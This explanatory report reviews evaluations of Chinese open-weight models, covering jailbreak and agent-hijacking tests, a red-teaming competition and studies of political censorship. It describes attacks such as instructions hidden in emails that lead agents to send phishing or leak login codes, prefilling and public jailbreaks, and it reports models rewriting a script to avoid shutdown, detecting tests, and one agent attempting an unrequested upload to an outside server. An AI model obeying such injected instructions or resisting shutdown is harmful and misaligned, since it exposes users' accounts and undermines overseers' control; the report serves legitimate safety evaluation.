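CAISI tested agent hijacking with AgentDojo, a public testing framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The agent does an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the task that the attacker has planted there. CAISI had previously added tasks to AgentDojo in which the attacker tries to make the agent send phishing emails, run malicious code or steal data.

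Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or sent out the user's login credentials.

NIST did not give the two failure rates behind the ratio of 12 in its release. If it is a ratio of average rates, the American average can't have been above about 8%, because R1-0528 can't have failed more than 100% of the time. But the ratio would be the same if R1-0528 failed 12% of the time and the American models 1%, or if the rates were 96% and 8%, and R1-0528 would be a very different product in those two cases.

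Press accounts of the full report give some absolute rates, but these are for the other two DeepSeek models. Ticong reported the result for two-factor codes, the one-time codes people use to log in, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported the phishing result.

| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek rate | American rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
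| Malicious requests with a jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | About 12 |
| Hijacking, all tasks | R1-0528 | Not in the release | Not in the release | 12 |
| Hijacking, sending out two-factor codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | About 9 |
| Hijacking, sending phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading model only) | None |

An agent that sends phishing emails in almost half of such attacks is unsafe to leave unattended with access to a mailbox, regardless of how the American models perform.

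The ratio of 12 also leaves out gpt-oss, since the frontier models in that comparison were GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI found only that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so it may have tied with the best of them. The gap between open-weight models may therefore have been small for hijacking, though it was large for jailbreaks. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* dropped the word "frontier" and applied the ratio to the American models in general.

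### The political mandate

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had created CAISI in June 2025 by restructuring the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), he assigned it to lead evaluations of American and "adversary" AI systems. When the results came out, Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

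The model developer Eric Hartford took this as proof that the report was industrial policy. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes and distributes models with their refusals removed, so he has a stake in how governments treat open-weight models, just as Lutnick has a stake in sales of American models.

CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick. MeriTalk quoted CAISI's disclaimers that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model", and that its measurements had known methodological limitations. The first disclaimer is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's word "dominates".

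The capability results were also more mixed than the release suggested. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) noted that DeepSeek's models nearly matched the American ones in science and mathematics, and were far better than their predecessors. FDD is a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls on China, so it had a reason to stress DeepSeek's progress. But the near-tie was in CAISI's results, and NIST's release didn't mention it.

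A political mandate can affect which models testers choose and which results they publicise or leave unpublished, but not how R1-0528 responds to a jailbreak. One later result suggests that CAISI doesn't publish only what suits the Commerce Department. In 2025, NIST's release emphasised that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its American reference model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

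Unpublished results are a greater concern. A June letter from Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), concerns reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. CAISI did not stop publishing altogether, since its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July. Still, an agency whose superiors can hold back its reports is less independent than a university group, even if every number it publishes is correct.

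### The choice of American models

The four American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with none from Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI. Yet NIST stated in its release that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to jailbreaking "than U.S. models".

A later hijacking competition showed how much this choice can matter. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. Three of the researchers worked at CAISI. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against five of the models:

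| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Attacks on DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded almost 11 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.5 and not quite three times as often as attacks on GPT-5. But V3.1 did slightly better than Amazon's Nova Premier and clearly better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it would have looked ordinary if those two had been the reference models.

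Participants in the competition chose their targets and varied in skill, and the organisers turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for Gemini, so the results are not a controlled ranking. The success rates are much lower than CAISI's, partly because they count every failed attempt and because an attack usually succeeded only if the agent's reply to the user didn't mention it. The competition did not include R1-0528, the model behind CAISI's ratio of 12. Even so, the results support the claim that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which is narrower than NIST's claim.

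CAISI could have made that correction in its post about the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The post reported that attackers had hijacked every model at least once and that the models differed sharply. It also repeated that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than "leading U.S. models", but didn't mention that two American models had done worse than V3.1.

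Hartford objects that CAISI "didn't compare to other open models" and asks where Llama, Mistral and Falcon were. His claim is wrong, because the evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight model that complied with only a minority of the jailbroken requests. This counts against his suggestion that DeepSeek's results were simply a consequence of releasing the weights.

One open-weight model can't represent all of them, though. Llama 3.1 405B had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, so including a Llama model might well have put an American model near DeepSeek's level. Hartford also calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gives no evidence, but Cisco's *How Safe Are GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models?* offers some support. Attacks on the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a related model that OpenAI trained to classify content, succeeded 17.55% of the time in single messages and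 91.84% over several turns. A model that resists CAISI's one technique can still fail in a longer conversation.

Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. That would help show whether DeepSeek was unusually careless for a young company, but a business choosing a model in September 2025 had no reason to consider GPT-3.

### Bare weights and complete services

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API. Ticong writes that CAISI tested all the models this way, but it can't have done so with the three closed models, which came with whatever safeguards their developers ran around them.

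This could greatly change the jailbreak result. In DeepSeek's own test, its filter stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks. If the filter worked half as well on CAISI's requests, the gap between DeepSeek's service and the American ones would be much smaller than 94% against 8%. CAISI acknowledged in 2026 that tests of the Chinese developers' interfaces might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

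The best reply is that CAISI tested what people download, which comes without DeepSeek's filter. CAISI gave this reason in 2026 for testing Chinese models without added safeguards and American ones with them. The missing filter also can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek's models complied far more often under the jailbreak than gpt-oss, which is also open-weight.

The objection is also weaker for hijacking, because an instruction to forward a login code may contain none of the keywords that trigger DeepSeek's filter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services may have included protections against hijacking that DeepSeek's weights lacked, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek's own service would have stopped these attacks.

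NIST went further than the tests allow when it extended its warning to consumers, because most consumers use DeepSeek through its app, which CAISI's security tests did not cover. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood had cited the evaluation in support of banning DeepSeek from government devices. A jailbreak test on downloaded weights is not a good reason for such a ban, though there may be others, including that the app sends users' messages to servers in China.

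### Is it a security threat?

Hartford accepts most of the measurements. He agrees that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American models with heavy safety training, and attributes this to DeepSeek spending less on such training. He objects to presenting an ordinary engineering weakness as a danger to the nation, and thinks this encouraged people to believe that the weights contained spyware.

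Hartford is right that CAISI found no backdoor and no sign that the models send data to China. NIST didn't claim otherwise in its release, but the release was easy to misread. It said that agents had "exfiltrated user login credentials", and a reader could miss that they did so in a simulation, following an outside attacker's instructions. Hartford also complains that NIST cited the nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January 2025 while warning about national security. He argues that this confuses the app, which sends data to China, with local copies, which don't. But it makes sense to count downloads alongside tests of the bare weights, because downloaded copies, unlike the app, lack DeepSeek's filter.

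Hartford suggests running the weights at home and monitoring the network to confirm that no data leaves the machine. This answers the fear of spyware but not the hijacking result. An agent that runs locally may still have permission to read email and send messages. If it obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email, it can send the user's passwords to a stranger without any involvement from DeepSeek. That is a security problem for the user even when the model runs locally.

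His complaint that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison is weaker. Ticong and Daily Security Review both report that CAISI paired V3.1 with GPT-5-mini and counted the full cost of finishing tasks. He has a better case against the private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other agencies, because outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly. But CAISI had a reason to keep them private, since developers could train on a published set of malicious requests. Anyone with enough computing power can also run R1-0528 against public requests and jailbreaks to see whether the result is similar.

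The national security claim is the hardest to support from these tests. The jailbreak rate measures how often the models complied with harmful requests, not whether their help would let someone do more damage. V3.1 was also less capable at hacking than its American rival GPT-5, solving 40% of the tasks on the Cybench benchmark compared with GPT-5's 74%. A capable attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for any open-weight model, American or Chinese. CAISI itself wrote in 2026 that people who host such models can get around the safeguards however robust they are. R1-0528's weak refusals make misuse easier mainly for people who can find a jailbreak online but can't retrain a model or get a copy that someone else has retrained.

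## Have later Chinese models become harder to misuse?

The leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026 refuse plain requests for dangerous help much more often than R1 did. But FAR.AI, the research group behind *Illusory Safety*, used simple jailbreaks to get two of them to give harmful answers to almost every request. In tests of models as agents, one withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, though it also worked on hacking tasks without a jailbreak.

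### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026), published on 1 May, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro only on capability and cost. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had included jailbreaks and hijacking, and CAISI gave no reason for leaving them out this time. It described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the best American models.

FAR.AI published a jailbreak test ten days later. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent V4 Pro requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack:

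| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer) | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak is the most damaging result for DeepSeek. Someone had shared it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek could have found this out by testing the jailbreak before releasing V4 Pro.

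Struppek and colleagues did not state how many requests they used or how they judged the answers. If their 99.6% success rate is a simple proportion, they must have judged at least 223 answers. Not knowing how they judged them matters more, because a lenient method could have counted vague answers as harmful. However, the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these attacks seem to have damaged its answers much less than some older jailbreaks did in tests by Nikolić and colleagues.

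FAR.AI presents the result as a warning about open-weight releases, because a developer can't fix copies already downloaded. But the researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's API, where the company can add or change filters at any time. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, a filter had lowered the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks to 4.3%. Either the API had no comparable filter in May 2026 or the filter didn't stop these attacks. FAR.AI did not say whether it had turned on the API's optional stricter checks.

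### GLM-5.2

CAISI tested safeguards again in July, when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and compared the model with American closed models and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

None of the attacks in CAISI's hijacking test hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI put agents in a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks in all three, using four malicious tasks. For each combination of model, task and kind of material, it picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on a separate set, so that a lucky result in the first set would not inflate the reported success rate.

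Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 against attacks that were already public, so CAISI also used a program that searches for new ones. GLM-5.2 resisted more of the program's attempts than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models did. This second test is harder to generalise from because it used only one malicious task and one kind of material, with five runs.

CAISI tested whether models would refuse 30 requests for hacking help, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It made each request plainly, then again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways. The best jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers, which CAISI measured by checking for keywords specific to each question.

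Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that nearly always complies under a jailbreak, as R1-0528 did, but too few for finer comparisons. If a model answered three of the 30, its true compliance rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it hacking work to do as an agent, a clear contrast with its answers to the malicious requests. The ten tasks came from ExploitBench, a public test in which the model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to write code that exploits it. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its filters stopped the work. Because there were only ten tasks, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 31%.

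The likely reason is that the ten tasks did not mention a malicious purpose. Security professionals also build exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused all such work would be much less useful for defence. But an attacker can avoid a refusal by leaving out the motive too. The help would also be useful to an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

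GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI kept the questions private and scored the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether GLM-5.2's answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

### Why CAISI left the American filters on

In the hijacking and refusal tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards on, including any filters their developers had built for subjects such as biology. The Chinese models had only the refusals trained into their weights. CAISI wanted to test each model as people would use it, and people who host a model themselves use it without a filter.

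For the capability tests, by contrast, CAISI used versions of the American models with the filters off. This also makes sense, because a filter that blocks a hacking task would make a model look less skilled than it is.

As in the 2025 evaluation, this setup can't separate the effect of training from that of filters. The American models' filters could largely explain both the gap in biology and those models' longer resistance to the hijacking program. CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, so it could have measured how much the filters contributed by asking each model the same biology questions with the filters on and off.

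Comparisons among the Chinese models don't have this problem, since all of them ran without filters. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and this finding is therefore better evidence about training than any of CAISI's comparisons with American models.

CAISI also called its results for open-weight models a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, because it tested the models only with prompts and did not remove any model's refusals. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team from the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that people could tamper with all of them despite their safeguards.

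### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The British and American institutes published the joint assessment on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights.

The institutes used all 41 ExploitBench tasks and a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

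K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it, so K3's one success doesn't mean it could break into a well-run company. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

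The assessment is strong evidence that K3 would do this kind of work, but it doesn't show that American models would refuse. UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so those models attempted the same attacks. The institutes did not report any tests of K3 with openly malicious requests or jailbreaks, or say whether Moonshot's filter was running. The filter could matter a great deal, given how differently K3 behaved on two hosts in Agarwal's audit.

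Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro in October, after removing hacking material from its training data. FAR.AI tested the new model's refusals in November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Prefilling worked in every area they tested and raised the rate to as much as 99.4%.

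The attackers reused the same short text for every request, so an attacker who had it would need no further skill or effort. A company that hosts K3.1 Pro can prevent prefilling by not letting customers write any part of the model's answer. Nobody can enforce that rule on people who run the weights themselves, so prefilling is a particular problem for open-weight models. Closed models can also be jailbroken by other methods, some of them cheaply. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

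### Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models

DeepSeek updated V4 Pro in August and commissioned Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform for AI risks in China, to evaluate the new version, V4 Pro 0813. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms make the results more credible than a company's tests of its own model, although DeepSeek still chose the tester.

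Concordia AI compared the update with the April version of V4 Pro, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3), and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It found the update substantially safer than the April version. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the update, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk.

Filters helped a lot but didn't restore the model's original safety in every area. They recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Even if the smallest recovery occurred where the attacks had done the least damage, about 22 points of the loss there would remain.

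These figures show that the updated model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, but they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's 98% to 100% because they measure drops in a safety score, not attack success rates. Concordia AI concluded that the updated model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, the model beat human baselines on some tests and might help with practical problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

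The evaluation also tested whether the model would act against its operator with no attacker involved. Without filters, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with filters on. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

A month earlier, Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covered tests by another Chinese group, Fangcun AI. According to AsiaOne's copy of the story, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still disable software meant to shut it down, and it followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

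DeepSeek responded to the wider problem with a risk policy on 3 December. The policy requires separate approval for offering a model on the company's hosted service and for releasing its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Separate approval is sensible because DeepSeek's filter protects only the hosted service. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether it will delay or prevent a release.

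There is less evidence on Alibaba's Qwen models. The security company F5 scores models on how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. In July 2026, Qwen3.5-397B scored 81.13, compared with 93.08 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, which seems inconsistent with CAISI's description of it as moderately robust to public jailbreaks. F5 and CAISI used different attacks, and F5's score combines jailbreaks and prompt injection, so it doesn't show which of them GLM-5.2 failed to resist.

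A newer Qwen model attracted attention for behavior that did not involve misuse. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule to detect malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that the model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

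Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) reports that the server's location made many people wonder about a backdoor. The account from Cohere, which sells competing models, doesn't establish one. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, the model sent a test string rather than user data, and it wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Whether or not there is a backdoor, an agent that occasionally contacts outside servers for no apparent reason needs restricted network access.

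### How the new models compare with R1

The improvement is clearest for direct requests. In the test by Marjanović and colleagues, R1 complied with almost half of the requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. In FAR.AI's test, V4 Pro complied with none of the direct requests and K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3%.

FAR.AI asked about extreme threats, which are probably the easiest requests to recognise. The cloud company Ubicloud used well-known public tests, and its results suggest that V4 Pro refuses less reliably elsewhere:

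| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.54 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.12 | 100.0 | 99.81 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.04 | 99.5 | 99.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.42 | 93.5 | 59.02 |

High refusal scores may also overstate how safe some models are. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated. If they refuse more often when they suspect a test, ordinary users would see fewer refusals than testers do. The jailbreak results would be no less worrying, because the models complied in those tests even though they might have recognised them.

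There is little sign that later models are better at resisting jailbreaks by a capable attacker. R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak in 2025, and FAR.AI's best attacks did at least as well against V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro. Ubicloud nevertheless gave V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. DeepSeek may have trained the model against the jailbreaks used in such public tests, and Ubicloud warns buyers not to rely on these tests alone.

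GLM-5.2 may be an exception. In CAISI's tests, it refused most malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But CAISI did not try prefilling or tailor jailbreaks to the model, and the low score F5 gave it is a reason to doubt that it resists other attacks.

Some Chinese developers have made real progress against hijacking. In CAISI's 2025 test, R1-0528 was far easier to hijack than the American frontier models. In 2026, GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack in CAISI's test, and Kimi K2.6 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8 in Ubicloud's. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 59.02 in Ubicloud's test, which suggests that DeepSeek has fallen behind its Chinese competitors here. Ubicloud used only ten scenarios from AgentDojo, but a 40-point gap is too large to dismiss as a detail of the scoring.

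On hijacking, the differences among Chinese models are now larger than the gap between the best of them and Claude. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes open-weight models in general as far behind on safety, which fits the jailbreak results for V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro but is too broad for hijacking.

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can use tools well enough to do serious hacking work, and neither model's safeguards prevented it in the government tests. There is no comparable result for R1, which DeepSeek did not build to use tools. For this kind of agentic misuse, the newer models are more dangerous than R1, even though they refuse more of the requests that R1 would have answered.

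## What political content do these models filter, and why?

R1 complied with many harmful requests, but it rarely gave a direct answer about Taiwan's status or the Tiananmen Square massacre. Political filtering takes four main forms. One of them, deletion, happens only on a company's own app or website, while the other three can also come from the model's weights.

| Behaviour | Example | In the weights? | On the company's app or website? |
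|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | R1 apologises and declines to discuss the significance of Tiananmen Square | Yes | Yes, by the model or a filter |
| Giving the official line | Asked about Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replies that Taiwan has always belonged to China | Yes | Yes |
| Omitting facts | A Chinese model describes internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall | Probably, though the best evidence comes from programming interfaces | Yes |
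| Deleting an answer after it appears | The app types out an account of the Tiananmen massacre, then replaces it with an apology | No | Yes |

In January 2025, Fortune reported that DeepSeek's app displayed several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang before replacing them with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." This replacement doesn't happen when people run R1 on their own machines.

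The app's filters can also block answers to ordinary questions. When Ablove and colleagues asked DeepSeek's chat site "Who is the leader of China?", the filter cut off the answer in at least four of five runs in each language, probably because the answer named Xi Jinping. Of the 240 question versions in their study, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Moonshot's Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. These counts include only blocks by external filters, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean it is the most open of the five. A model that gives the official line by itself rarely has to be blocked.

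### What R1's weights filter

Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing models, made an early attempt to measure the filtering. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Promptfoo's chief executive, Webster, described a set of 1,360 prompts with about 20 on each sensitive topic. R1 filtered about 85% of them. Webster had noticed that R1 skipped its chain of thought when it gave a canned political answer, so he counted every answer without reasoning as filtered.

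The 85% refusal rate is a poor measure of political filtering, because many of the prompts also ask for help with something illegal or harmful. One asks how to get around media restrictions in Taipei to broadcast pro-independence messages. When Naseh and colleagues tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the published prompts, it refused about 83% of them.

For *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues built a set of questions that avoids this problem. They took topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 filtered. R1 gave the official line on 97.3% of these and refused 2.7%, so a tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the filtering.

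The researchers kept only the questions that R1 filtered, so the set can't show how often R1 filters political questions in general. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 filtered every question on 66 topics and more than 90% on another 20. The lowest rate they highlight was 20 of 30, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. If no topic had a lower rate, R1 filtered at least 95% of all 2,880 questions.

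The filtering depended on the type of task as well as the topic. R1 showed no sign of filtering when it summarised and translated the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects.

Other models filtered far fewer of the 10,030 questions. DeepSeek-V3 filtered 13.4%, R1's six distilled models between 0.15% and 0.30%, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 questions. The researchers had chosen the questions because R1 filtered them, which somewhat exaggerates the differences. But R1 also filtered nearly everything in the 96-topic test, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap this large.

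These results also suggest that R1's filtering came from its final round of reinforcement learning, which the distilled models did not go through. The distilled models hardly filtered at all, even though DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples that it had apparently also used for R1. The base model is unlikely to be the main cause, because V3 started from the same one and filtered much less. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this explanation, and R1, the larger model, may instead have learned more from a few political examples in the shared data.

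Creating such a filter takes very little training. Naseh and colleagues added 30 filtered answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then filtered 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores barely fell. But it also filtered more questions on other political topics, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions.

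### Refusals, omissions and invented facts

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations with most of the models. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

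DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate is compatible with the much higher filtering rate in *R1dacted*, because Pan and Xu counted only short answers containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals. A paragraph of official policy on Taiwan would have counted as an answer. Pan and Xu's questions also included 30 on less sensitive subjects.

Some of the answers were wrong in ways that users might not notice. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Another answered that there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. That gap is less certain than the gap in refusals, because the automatic scoring matched human scoring only 83% of the time. A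 model can also invent facts about an obscure dissident simply because its training data contains little about him.

Filtering can extend to harmless subjects. DeepSeek's model refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

### How CAISI scores official narratives

CAISI tests how much models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's official line, using free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Daily Security Review reports that the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 of these questions. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. An answer that agreed with one of four applicable talking points would score 25%.

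A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is open about politics. Unless CAISI counts refusals as agreement, a model could score zero by refusing every question.

In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The fourfold ratio therefore fits V3.1's Chinese results better than its English ones, where the rate was only about twice the American one. NIST's CAISI tested the model weights directly, so DeepSeek's filter couldn't have affected these results.

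CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, close to R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It scored only 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%.

Other evidence supports CAISI's view of R1-0528. China Media Project (2025) cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that the model was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version as of June 2025 and often answered sensitive questions with stock government phrases.

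The language of a question affects how much these models filter, but the effect varies by model. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions, R1 filtered 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Someone who tests only in English would find heavy filtering in R1 but little in Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, when Ablove and colleagues tested an earlier Kimi model, the filters on Kimi's website blocked almost as many questions in English (37 of 80) as in simplified Chinese (39).

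### Evidence from 2026

There is less evidence on newer models. CAISI gave no narrative score for DeepSeek V4 Pro that could be compared with V3.1's.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 provides the best sign that the filtering has continued. *R1dacted* had found almost no filtering in QwQ-32B, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* treated Qwen3.5 and R1-0528 as censored models and found that techniques for getting truthful answers from other censored Chinese models also made these two more truthful. The models must therefore have contained at least some of the facts that they left out or misstated.

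DeepSeek's models can also bring up official Chinese positions without being asked. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek was vague about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and added that China had always supported peace. In a separate audit of seven questions about the war, DeepSeek's answers were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian repeated the Kremlin's claims. Seven questions are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens.

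American models also refuse some political requests. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of such requests about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

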